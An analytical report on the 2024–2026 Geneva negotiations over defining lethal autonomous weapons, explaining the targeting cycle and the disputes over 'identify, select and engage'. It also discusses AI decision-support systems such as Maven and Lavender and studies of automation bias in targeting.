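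So even without autonomous weapons, commanders already make some decisions in advance about whole categories of target. They decide how important loaded Scud launchers are, how much collateral damage is acceptable and who may approve an attack. But a person then applies those decisions to a particular vehicle. Deliberate and dynamic targeting can also overlap. Planners may prepare an attack on a launcher through the deliberate cycle without scheduling it, then carry it out through the dynamic cycle when someone finds the launcher.

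### What software can take over

Software already helps at every stage, although Sari finds no existing system that automates the whole process. Software is particularly well suited to finding things, because this means searching more video, satellite pictures and intercepted signals than analysts could study. A program could flag the wheel tracks outside the barn, or compare the vehicle's shape and heat with those of known launchers. Armed forces reportedly also use AI to rank targets. Such programs, the best known of which is the US military's Maven, are decision-support systems, and people decide whether their output leads to any use of force.

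Checking information can be only partly automated. A program can easily establish whether a phone that analysts link to the launcher's crew was at the barn on Tuesday. Judging whether the informant is telling the truth is harder. He may want revenge on the farmer, or be repeating a rumour the enemy started. Two reports that agree may come from the same person. Sari notes that judging credibility usually depends on qualitative assessments that are hard to turn into fixed rules.

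A modern language model could probably read the informant's earlier reports and point out contradictions, but it would be hard to know when to trust its assessment. Developers can test an image classifier on thousands of pictures of known vehicles, but they seldom have reports from thousands of informants who are known to have lied or told the truth. The enemy also has a strong incentive to invent lies unlike those in the test data.

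Legal judgement raises a different problem. Software can calculate a blast radius and estimate how many people live within it, but it cannot settle the allies' dispute about the hospital, because its programmers would first have to adopt one side's position. A casualty estimate also does not show whether the expected deaths are excessive. NATO describes its estimation method as an aid to the commander's judgement, not a replacement for it.

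These limits help explain why an autonomous weapon usually takes over only the last steps. Sari argues that to carry out the whole cycle, a weapon would need nearly the computing power of an intelligence centre, live access to the wider intelligence network and the ability to judge sources. A small munition has little room for computers, and jamming may cut its connection. It also has little need to repeat the early steps, because headquarters can decide once, before launch, that enemy launchers are lawful and worthwhile targets and then load a target profile into fifty munitions.

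The Kargu attack in Libya is the most cited counterexample, but the UN panel's account of it, even if accurate, does not establish that the drone developed targets, tested intelligence or carried out formal validation on board.

Sari uses the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars, as a model case. People choose the area, decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, load a library of radar signals and set how certain a match must be. The Harpy then searches the area, compares the signals it detects with the library and dives onto a transmitter that matches. Its operators do not need to know in advance where any radar is. A cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates takes over less of the targeting cycle, because people have already chosen the specific object it will hit.

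One match by the Harpy replaces several checks in the deliberate cycle. Sari describes a positive match in such a weapon as both validation and approval. For the launcher in the barn, a board validated the target, a commander approved the attack and a crew looked at the target before releasing the bomb. If a loitering munition had found the launcher on its own, a single comparison between sensor data and a stored profile would have replaced those three decisions.

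### Where is the human control?

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied how armed forces choose targets in practice, argued in articles published in 2018 and 2019 that the debate on autonomous weapons concentrates too heavily on the final moment. In her account, many people exercise control in a modern military operation at different times, by setting objectives, developing targets, choosing weapons and giving approval. Someone who looks only at the trigger, or only at the relationship between one operator and one weapon, will miss most of this control.

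The attack on the barn illustrates her point. The crew did not discover the launcher, assess the informant or calculate the danger to the farmhouse. If cloud had covered the village, they might have dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the coordinates without seeing the target, relying on other people to have identified it. The attack would have satisfied a rule that only required a human to release the weapon, regardless of the quality of the decisions that led to it.

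Two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law, had made a related argument in a joint 2015 report. They accepted that no human is in the loop, in the narrow sense, once an autonomous weapon is selecting and attacking targets. But they placed humans in a "wider loop" that includes setting the target criteria, weighing the likely consequences and deciding to deploy the weapon. On this view, people can keep meaningful control over an attack by making those earlier decisions carefully and with enough information.

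The main reply is that these earlier decisions concern categories, but attacks harm individuals. Suppose the force sends a loitering munition into the valley with a profile of the launcher. The Council has approved missiles as a target set, lawyers have confirmed that launchers are military objectives, and the commander has chosen the valley and the hour. Then a farmer drives past with long irrigation pipes on his lorry. Even if those decisions were all sound, none of them was about him. As Sari puts it, one can know that mobile launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. He argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to that particular object.

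This reply shows that the deliberate cycle is a poor model for many autonomous weapons. In the attack on the barn, many people shared control, but from the second phase onwards they were all dealing with the same launcher. Many people also share control over the munition, but they all finish their work before anyone knows which vehicle it will attack. Even if Ekelhof's description of military practice is right, it would not by itself show that the wider loop is sufficient for such a weapon.

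How far the wider loop can compensate depends on the place and the target profile. If the force has good evidence that civilians have left the valley, and the munition searches for only twenty minutes, a decision to attack launchers in general applies to nearly everything the munition could hit. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons now operate in such conditions, sometimes with barriers to keep civilians out. If the force makes the same decision for a road with ordinary farm traffic, farmers' safety depends on how accurately the munition matches what it detects to the target profile.

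Spreading control also makes it easier for each person to assume that somebody else has checked. NATO tries to prevent this by stating that lower commanders keep their own legal responsibilities even for targets that others have validated. In a later work that Sari cites, Ekelhof concludes that "the law and the procedure are not the same", because a single intelligence source may sometimes be enough for a formal positive identification without showing that the object is a lawful target.

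An assessment of human control has to cover both the planning and the strike, because care at one stage does not make up for carelessness at the other. It should examine who wrote the target profile, chose the area and judged the risk to civilians, and whether anyone could still distinguish a farmer's lorry from a launcher before the weapon struck.

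## What "identify, select and engage" cover

Governments meeting in Geneva describe a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) by three functions: identifying, selecting and engaging a target. The targeting cycle has more than three steps, so each function includes several, and delegations have argued since 2014 about which steps belong to each. The answer determines which weapons any later rules would cover.

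### How the wording changed

"Engage" means using force against a target, and Sari found no delegation that had proposed another meaning. The meanings of "identify" and "select" have been less stable, as the successive wordings he collected show.

| Date | Where the wording appears | Functions of the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | ICRC expert meeting | "acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets" |
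| April 2015 | ICRC statement | Selecting and attacking, where "select" includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking |
| 2019 | Expert group's report | "identification, selection or engagement of a target" |
| August 2024 | Rolling text | "identify, select and engage a target", or support these tasks |
| November 2024 | Rolling text | "identify and/or select, and engage" |
| May 2025 | Rolling text | "select and engage" |
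| December 2025 | Rolling text | "identify, select, and engage" |
| June 2026 | Rolling text | The same three verbs, with an exclusion for targets that people have determined |
| September 2026 | Final report | "identifying, selecting, and engaging", with further conditions |

The ICRC's 2015 definition put everything between switching on the sensors and firing under "select". The ICRC did not keep to it strictly, and four days after presenting it told the same meeting that the critical functions were identifying, selecting and attacking. Britain drew a different line in 2018. In keeping with its idea of autonomy as understanding, it held that guns like the Phalanx can detect a target from parameters that a person has set, but cannot both detect and select one by their own reasoning.

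In 2019 the expert group listed identification separately and joined the three functions with "or". In 2025, delegations that wanted "and" cited this passage as precedent, apparently without noticing that it used "or". The first rolling text, in August 2024, also covered systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks". Read literally, this wording would have covered software that only recommends targets. It did not appear in the next draft, ten weeks later.

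In May 2025 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed "identify" because he reasoned that a weapon normally has to identify a target before it can select one, so "select" already covered both. Many delegations liked the shorter text because it left fewer loopholes. Others insisted that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting, and feared that the shorter text blurred the line between LAWS and weapons outside the talks. The argument took up much of the September 2025 session. *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), a list kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, shows three papers from the chair on the subject in three days. On the last day, the ICRC proposed a compromise that would restore "identify" and define it, reversing its 2015 position. The December draft restored "identify" but left out the definition.

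The final wording came very late. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair told delegates on 31 August that he had circulated a new text in June, a draft report in July and more suggestions on 11 August. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists another set of suggestions, dated 31 August, for the definition alone. On the last evening the chair proposed stopping the clock so that delegates could finish. They reached agreement overnight, and Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots complained that three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours", as Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026) reported.

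Paragraph 25 of the group's report, which Sari quotes on EJIL: Talk!, describes a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Three sub-paragraphs cover targets that people have chosen beforehand (a), uses that kill nobody (b) and possible later changes (c). The chair called the whole text a working characterisation, a more modest term than "definition".

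"Operating together" replaced "functionally integrated". On Sari's reading, the older phrase covered only parts that a weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends wind data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The chair told delegates that the new phrase conveys the same meaning, but Sari doubts it. In a network, one drone may film a vehicle, a distant computer may compare the footage with a profile, and whichever launcher is nearest may fire. These machines operate together, perhaps only for that one attack, so it may not be possible to tell in advance which of them make up the LAWS. A government might then have to conduct a legal weapons review of an unarmed surveillance drone. One advantage of the looser phrase is that a manufacturer cannot avoid the definition by putting the sensor on one vehicle and the gun on another.

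The phrase "capable of" settled a smaller dispute. According to a United Nations transcript of the 1 September debate, Israel preferred components that operate together "to identify, select, and engage", which would have tied the definition more closely to what the components are for. Norway, Canada and others backed a British proposal to write "can", which would have tied it more closely to what they are able to do. Another United Nations transcript records the chair explaining, before the report's adoption, that the characterisation does not depend on the purpose of a system's design or on its primary function, and that the group had considered proposals of that kind without adopting them.

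The dispute over "lethal" is much older. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) lists China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among the states that wanted to keep the word because it is in the group's mandate. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland and many others thought it unnecessary because IHL does not distinguish weapons by whether they kill. In the final week, Israel, Japan and Greece supported adding "with lethal force" to the paragraph. Belgium objected that this could exclude cyber and less-than-lethal weapons, and Norway, Canada and Denmark were willing to accept plain "force". The adopted words about "loss of life" look narrower than either, but the chair explained that "is capable of" applies to them too. A weapon therefore qualifies if it is able to kill, even if it has never killed anyone and its mission will not. The Phalanx qualifies even if it only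 ever fires at missiles, since its shells could kill a pilot. An autonomous weapon that could not kill anyone would apparently not qualify.

### Five meanings of "identify"

The chair acknowledged in a 2025 paper that delegates were using "multiple versions of identification". Sari counts at least five. They are easiest to tell apart with the earlier example of a force that sends a loitering munition into a valley to look for rocket launchers:

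1. *Detecting.* The munition's camera picks out an object from the fields around it, without establishing what the object is.
2. *Confirming a preset target.* An officer has ordered a strike on the one launcher that left the barn, and the munition confirms that the vehicle below is that launcher.
3. *Matching to a profile.* The munition searches the valley, compares each vehicle with the stored profile and finds one that fits.
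4. *Building the profile.* Before the launch, analysts decide which shapes, sizes and heat patterns mark a launcher.
5. *Legal classification.* Someone determines that the vehicle is a military objective and that the force may attack it.

Matching is now the dominant meaning. The ICRC's compromise of September 2025 used it, describing a process in which a system "scans an environment for potential targets" and compares what it finds with an existing profile. *Target profiles* (2020), from the British disarmament group Article 36, had similarly suggested the target profile as a building block for the definition, because autonomous weapons come in many physical forms but share this technical process. Starting from the profile might have avoided much of the later argument about verbs.

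Reading "identify" to include building the target profile could do the most damage to the definition. A LAWS has to identify its target without human intervention, so under this reading it would have to build its own profile. People write the Phalanx's threat criteria and load the radar signatures into the Harpy, so neither weapon would be a LAWS, although both find and attack targets by themselves. Sari notes a widespread assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own target sets. If that is correct, the definition would cover almost nothing. Varella reports that the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security and Utrecht University warned the delegates about this problem in September 2025. The ICRC was also concerned that the word might require every LAWS to have "the ability to pre-set their own target profile".

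If "identify" meant classifying a target under the law, the definition would also exclude most weapons. A munition that matches a shape does not make a legal judgment, because lawyers decided before the launch that rocket launchers are military objectives. Yet at the March 2026 session some delegations welcomed the return of "identify" because it strengthened the link with the principle of distinction. They are unlikely to have wanted a definition that covers so few weapons. More likely they took the word as a reminder that someone has to tell soldiers from civilians. It is sensible to want that from a rule, but it doesn't describe well what a machine does.

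If "identify" means "detect", the term is too broad, because almost any weapon with a camera or a radar detects things.

The drafters dealt with the worst reading in a separate clause. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS provided that a system still counts as autonomous if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". By June 2026 the clause covered people who design, programme or otherwise determine a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Under either version, a government cannot use the fact that engineers wrote the Harpy's library to argue that the weapon is not autonomous. The clause also partly rules out the legal meaning, since a lawyer who approves launchers as a category has helped to determine a set of potential targets, but it does not decide between the remaining meanings.

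Sari reasons that if "identify" covers gathering and interpreting information, "select" must mean something else, which can only be the decision. Additional Protocol I uses "select" in this sense, requiring attackers who can choose between several military objectives to select the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. The International Criminal Court, in its 2019 judgment on the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda, likewise referred to "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack".

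Identifying and selecting targets are easy to separate in a headquarters, where analysts identify and commanders choose, but harder to separate in a small munition. If the munition is in effect programmed to attack the first vehicle that fits its target description, finding a match and deciding to attack are one event in the software. Selection becomes visible as a separate step only when there is more than one match, such as two launchers in view, and the munition has to pick one.

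### "And" or "or"

The other drafting dispute was about logic. Let I, S and E stand for identifying, selecting and engaging a target without a person. The drafts combined them in three ways:

- *I and S and E*: the weapon has to perform all three functions. The August 2024 draft took this form, as has every version since December 2025.
- *(I or S) and E*: the weapon has to engage by itself and perform at least one of the other functions. This was the "and/or" of November 2024.
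- *I or S or E*: any single function is enough, as in 2019.

Whatever satisfies the strictest formula also satisfies the looser ones. The table shows where they part, taking "identify" to mean matching to a profile.

| System | I | S | E | I and S and E | (I or S) and E | I or S or E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that searches for radars and attacks them | Yes | Yes | Yes | In | In | In |
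| Gun that finds targets but fires only at those a person approves | Yes | No | Yes | Out | In | In |
| Gun that chooses among targets people have identified, then fires | No | Yes | Yes | Out | In | In |
| Missile that homes on a tank the gunner picked | No | No | Yes | Out | Out | In |
| Software that flags possible targets for an officer | Yes | No | No | Out | Out | In |
| Drone that a pilot aims and fires by hand | No | No | No | Out | Out | Out |

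Reading "identify" as confirming a preset target brings the homing missile under the November 2024 formula, because the missile recognises the tank it was sent to hit and so both identifies and engages it. Delegations could not settle the connecting word without also settling the meaning of "identify", and they argued about both for most of 2025.

Supporters of "and/or" worried about loopholes. Under "and", a government can take a weapon out of the definition by giving a person just one of the three functions. For example, it could require a soldier to approve each target the gun's software proposes. On paper, the gun would then no longer select targets, even if the soldier approved all of them.

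Supporters of "and" did not want to prohibit or regulate weapons that they already owned, that armed forces use lawfully and that, in their view, are not LAWS. The usual examples were homing and fire-and-forget missiles. France and several others answered that a weapon within the description is not thereby illegal, because the prohibitions are in a different part of the text. That is correct, but it does not fully resolve the concern. The drafts also asked states to limit how long and how widely a LAWS operates, so even a lawful missile would be subject to new conditions if the description covered it.

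Some governments did not treat the choice between "and" and "or" as a matter of principle. In 2022 a group led by the United States used "or". The next year a group with some of the same members submitted draft treaty articles with "and" in the preamble and "or" in the second article.

The "and" wording prevailed. Sari thinks supporters of "and/or" lost little, because the only weapons their wording would add are the two guns in the table. One gun waits for approval, so a person has settled on the specific target before it fires. The other chooses among targets people have identified, and he finds it hard to see how that would work. Either people would do all the identifying and leave every decision to the machine, or the machine would apply a fixed rule to objects that people had already picked out one by one. In his view, both guns are in effect engaging preselected targets, which paragraph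 25(a) deals with separately. His argument is convincing if the person who approves a target has actually examined it, but it doesn't address the soldier who approves everything, which was the loophole that supporters of "and/or" had in mind.

### Targets that people have already determined

Under the clause about human-set parameters, a weapon can count as a LAWS even if people describe its target in advance. At the March 2026 session, some delegations objected that the description now covered homing missiles, such as one that a pilot fires at a particular tank. The draft gained an exclusion on 5 March to meet this objection. The June version excludes a system when the people who plan, approve or conduct the attack have themselves chosen "the specific target or group of targets".

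A munition is therefore a LAWS if it searches for a kind of target, such as "rocket launchers in this valley", but not if it is sent after a particular one, such as "the launcher that has just left the barn".

The word "group" makes this distinction less clear, because an army could call all enemy vehicles a group. Before the adoption, the chair explained for the record that a specific group is one the personnel have themselves determined, such as a formation they have identified, and not a class within which the system finds its own targets. Three days earlier, Norway's delegate had said that a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road would be a group, so the exclusion would apply, but that three individual fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not be one, even if the operator had chosen each of them.

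The Norwegian example shows that the two explanations may conflict. A commander who names three fighters has personally determined the targets, which seems to satisfy the chair's test, but Norway would still count the weapon as a LAWS. Norway's result is hard to defend if the purpose is to establish who chose the target, because a person chose all three. It makes more sense as a way to keep the exclusion narrow.

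The delegates' last big argument over the paragraph was about timing. Suppose an officer orders a munition to destroy a launcher with a known registration number and lets it search for two days. A person has chosen the target, but no one has decided whether the strike will happen on an empty track or beside a petrol station. On 31 August 2026 Brazil argued that choosing the target should not be enough for the exclusion to apply. The chair then proposed that personnel must determine the target "and the moment of engagement".

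Because these words add a condition to an exclusion, they would keep more weapons inside the definition. Israel objected for this reason, arguing that the essential question is who determines the target, and that a person who has done so has already made the critical judgement. China pointed out that armed forces have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War, and that their operators never know in advance exactly when the weapons will be triggered. The new words would therefore bring in many weapons that are not autonomous. China was willing to treat the moment as a factor to consider, but not as a requirement.

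Others looked for a softer term. Britain suggested the "circumstances of engagement", which Germany, Norway, Canada, South Africa and Denmark supported. The United States suggested the "timing of attack", which Japan preferred because the precise moment might be technically impossible to fix. Singapore objected to the British wording because nobody can "determine" the weather or what an enemy will do, so the most one can ask is that personnel take the anticipated circumstances into account. South Korea agreed.

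Israel had the better argument on the narrow issue, because a test based on who chooses the target should give the same result even if the strike comes an hour later. But Brazil and Norway were right that the delay matters for civilians. Japan observed that later paragraphs of the report already dealt with the circumstances of an attack, but those paragraphs would not apply to a weapon that the exclusion had removed from the report. The munition with two days to search would then be subject only to general IHL, not to the report's measures on duration and area. The chair's recorded explanation covered groups, categories and capability, but not timing.

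### Missiles, mines and drones

The exclusion was made because of homing missiles, and it clearly covers most of them. A cruise missile that flies to fixed coordinates does not select anything. An anti-radar missile fired at one particular radar uses the radar's signal only to steer. Some missiles lock on after launch, when the target is not yet in view, but the United States told the group that operators generally fire them expecting them to find the intended target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) explains that US policy reaches the same result by classing fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous, since an operator has selected the target.

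A missile is harder to classify if it can operate either semi-autonomously or autonomously. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a US statement to the talks, describes a missile that recognises enemy tanks. It is semi-autonomous when the operator identifies a tank and fires at it, but autonomous when the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find a tank itself. The exclusion in paragraph 25(a) makes the same distinction.

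The opening words of the paragraph depend on what a weapon can do, while the exclusion depends on what people do with it in a particular attack. This combination is awkward. It is workable in a rule about attacks, since a commander knows before firing whether anyone has picked a target, but not in a rule about buying or reviewing weapons, because at that stage there is no attack or target. A careful reviewer would have to treat any missile with a search mode as a LAWS, whatever the air force intends to do with it.

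The exclusion cannot apply to mines, because the soldier who buries one does not know who or what will set it off. Mines therefore fall outside the definition only if they do not identify or select targets. Sari argues that they do neither, since a mine simply reacts, without applying any discriminating criteria. This is persuasive for a pressure mine, which explodes under a soldier, a child or a cow. The ICRC nevertheless counts landmines as autonomous weapons. Sari's reason would also not apply to a more advanced mine that compared a vehicle's engine noise with stored recordings and exploded only under tanks. Such a mine would do what the Harpy does, except that it would wait for targets instead of searching for them. In practice, delegations have set mines aside because another CCW protocol, Amended Protocol II, already regulates them, which is reasonable but has little to do with whether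 mines identify, select or engage targets.

Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance, such as those with the TAF module described earlier, mostly resemble the missile fired at a chosen tank. The pilot has determined the specific target and the approximate moment of attack before the radio link fails, so the drone would fall outside even the stricter August and September wordings.

Suppose, though, that the chosen vehicle drives behind some trees and two similar ones come out. If the software stops tracking, it has not chosen a target. If it picks whichever vehicle better fits the stored image, it has chosen between them, and the pilot's decision no longer determines which vehicle the drone hits. An exclusion that depends on a person determining the target should then stop applying. Whether it does may depend on a few lines of tracking code that diplomats will never see and the pilot may not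 know about.

Whether Kargu-2, the version of the Turkish munition in the reports from Libya, meets the definition depends on disputed facts. The UN panel of experts described munitions with a true "fire, forget and find" capability, used against retreating forces in March 2020. If "find" means that operators sent the munitions to look for vehicles or fighters and attack whatever matched, Kargu-2 meets even the strictest formula in the table. If an operator had picked out each target beforehand, the exclusion applies and the attack was closer to firing a guided missile. An investigator would need to establish which of these happened.

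The meaning of "identify" also affects whether the Kargu-2, the subject of the best-known report of an attack by an autonomous weapon, counts as one. If identifying a target included building the target profile, the Kargu-2 would not count even if the panel's account was entirely correct, because the account does not show that the munition built its own profile.

### Two verbs or three

Six days before the final session opened, Sari urged the group to return to "select and engage". His article, *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), starts from the targeting cycle, in which people do part of the work before launch and the weapon does the rest. Identification and selection are therefore both partly human and partly mechanical, even in a fully autonomous weapon. Listing "identify, select and engage" wrongly suggests that each is a separate task that either a person or the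 machine does from start to finish.

Sari adds in his longer paper that some tasks fit neither verb. Quality control, for example, produces no new information about a target and makes no choice about it. Setting the match threshold determines how later identification will work. He would let "select" cover all of these tasks, keep the exclusion for targets that people have determined, and ask which tasks people perform before activation and which they leave to the weapon. He also thinks a broad "select" would make the loophole harder to use, since a government could no longer point to a person with a small part in one function and declare the weapon non-autonomous.

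Supporters of the third verb mainly replied that it is accurate. Sri Lanka told the March session that identifying and selecting are two distinct steps in the targeting cycle, and others said the longer list reflected the cycle better. In August, Nigeria called the three-function wording clear, functional and technologically neutral, according to a United Nations transcript. These replies do not address Sari's point that identifying and selecting are both spread across people and machines.

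A stronger reply is that deleting "identify" would only move the difficulty into "select". Sari's broad "select" includes choosing the categories and building the profiles, which people do. A government that wanted a narrow definition could then argue that its weapon does not select targets "without intervention", because its engineers did part of the selecting. The clause that lets people set the parameters prevents this argument, whether the definition uses two verbs or three. In the cases above, a definition with that clause and the exclusion covers the loitering munition but not the missile fired at a chosen tank, whichever list of verbs the drafters use.

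Sari is right that the third verb adds little, but deleting it would not have achieved much either. The loophole that worried the supporters of "and/or" survives in both versions because it no longer depends on the verbs. An officer may spend five seconds approving a target that software found, described and ranked. If that counts as determining the specific target, the weapon that strikes it is not a LAWS. Neither the June draft nor the chair's explanation sets a minimum for how much the officer has to know.

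## AI that proposes targets for a human to approve

A *decision-support system* is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for an officer to approve, but does not apply force itself. US forces relied on one to help choose targets in the 2026 war with Iran, in which they struck thousands of targets.

### Why the definition leaves the software out

Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that support software can describe a situation (for example, by flagging vehicles in a video), forecast enemy movements, or recommend an action such as striking a particular target. *Stop Saying "AI"* similarly distinguishes software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. A program that counts lorries in a satellite picture automates part of identification. If it also ranks them in a list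 of targets, it does part of the selection, because an officer working down the list may never reach the fiftieth entry.

Neither program engages anything, and because the Geneva definition joins its three functions with "and", that is enough to leave the software out.

The missile that strikes an approved target usually falls outside the definition too, because of the exclusion for targets that people have determined. Suppose an engineer splits an autonomous weapon in two, moving its search software to a headquarters, leaving the missile on its launcher and requiring an officer to approve each target. Neither part both selects and engages targets, and only the officer's approval keeps the combined system outside the definition. What the officer does before approving a target therefore matters a great deal.

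Some weapons can be set to engage with or without an operator's approval. In manual mode, the American Patriot air-defence system detects and selects a target but leaves the engagement to its operator, while in "auto-fire" mode it engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the difference between support software and an autonomous weapon can lie in configuration and orders rather than in the machine. They also mention experimental programmes that link support software to fire control, so that the software can automatically cue a weapon for the user.

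Support software helps select targets, but a person orders the use of force, so the reasoning behind the functional test does not clearly settle whether rules should cover such software. Blanchard and Bruun stress that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to a strike, whereas one by support software harms someone only if a person acts on it. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, provided the person would notice a mistake.

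### Maven

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The name covers several efforts, and the best documented is a software platform called the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, draws on public demonstrations, interviews, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents.

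In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. The platform shows data such as drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video with yellow boxes. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user picks one of these targets and the software proposes aircraft or other forces that could strike it, comparing them by time, distance and fuel. The user chooses which to send, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

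Language models let analysts ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The model used so far has been Anthropic's Claude. An anonymous US official quoted in a recent book on Maven said that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps's cell had about 20 people, while the earlier one had more than 2,000. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but CSIS's evidence is about speed and staffing and includes no error rate.

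### Gospel and Lavender

Most public knowledge of Israel's systems comes from news reports. Blanchard and Bruun cite one official document, an Israeli army press release from June 2024, whose title associates the technology with "intelligence processing". They qualify nearly everything else with "reportedly".

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends targets. According to reports Sari cites, it compares telephone, image and location data, and might confirm that a flagged phone is at a particular address before generating an alert. A human formally authorises each strike. Lavender searches large databases of suspected combatants and recommends individuals as targets. A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when someone already on a target list reaches a given place.

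Blanchard and Bruun describe how software can propose people as targets by comparing their habits with those of suspected fighters and flagging close matches. A match may have an innocent cause, because a doctor or a cousin may phone the same people as a fighter and visit the same houses.

Early reports claimed that officers had only seconds to decide on each person Lavender proposed. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say this is probably wrong. Relying on a later *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute Israel's use of Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders had accepted in the rules of engagement. But if a commander accepts a certain score as sufficient and officers then apply it to each name, the score largely determines who is selected, however long each officer takes.

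### The 2026 war with Iran

Official statements about AI in the US campaign, which began on 28 February 2026, are brief. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in a March video that AI tools sifted data in seconds and that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot. DefenseScoop, a military technology news site, reported that he named no system. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* (2026) gives Central Command's totals as 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April.

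The evidence for the link to Maven comes from officials' reported statements and from the press. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that senior US officials said Maven had identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, and cites news reports that Maven used Claude during the war.

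None of these accounts says how long a person spent on each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many teams work at once, and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war. The number of staff matters more than the total number of targets. If 20 people working twelve hours each shared a thousand targets, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's attention. With 2,000 people, it would get 24 hours. Maven is attractive because it needs fewer staff, but this also reduces the human attention each target gets, unless the software removes only work that added nothing to the checking. Some of that work surely did add nothing, since Maven's founding director said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time just getting the data together.

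On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly pupils. Klare notes that the *New York Times*, citing US officials, reported that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), published in March, found no confirmation of whether AI had played any part in the strike. Minab is not evidence for or against support software unless investigators establish that AI was involved.

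### Do people defer to the machine?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Either can lead to deaths. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe two Patriot accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Faulty automated tracking and identification and an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings both contributed. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

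The most alarming experimental results are in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In each round, participants saw eight pictures for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, but not that its opinions were random.

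When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the laboratory reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases. In an online version with 423 people, the figure was 67.3 per cent. Accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. The participants had little basis for rejecting the robot's opinion, since they could not look at the symbols again and their confidence in their first answers averaged only about 55 per cent. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

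Horowitz and Kahn used a task whose answers people could check. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seven or ten seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, judging by features such as its wings and tail. Participants then received advice from a human analyst or an algorithm, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. After advice from AI, people who knew least about it switched about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Some knowledge of AI seems to produce more reliance on it than very little or a lot, though some of these switches were to the right answer.

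Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer by eye, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those shares include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. Training may explain the difference, but the study cannot prove this, because the civilians took the survey three years earlier. The cadets also did much better in the practice rounds, although the statistical model adjusts for that.

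The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure probably overstates their aversion to the advice. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. It therefore seems to include many rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's answer, so the cadet had nothing to change.

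The study closest to real targeting gives evidence against automation bias. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the study's abstract, which describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a real targeting system. The participants were averse to the algorithm, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Features that explained the recommendations reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

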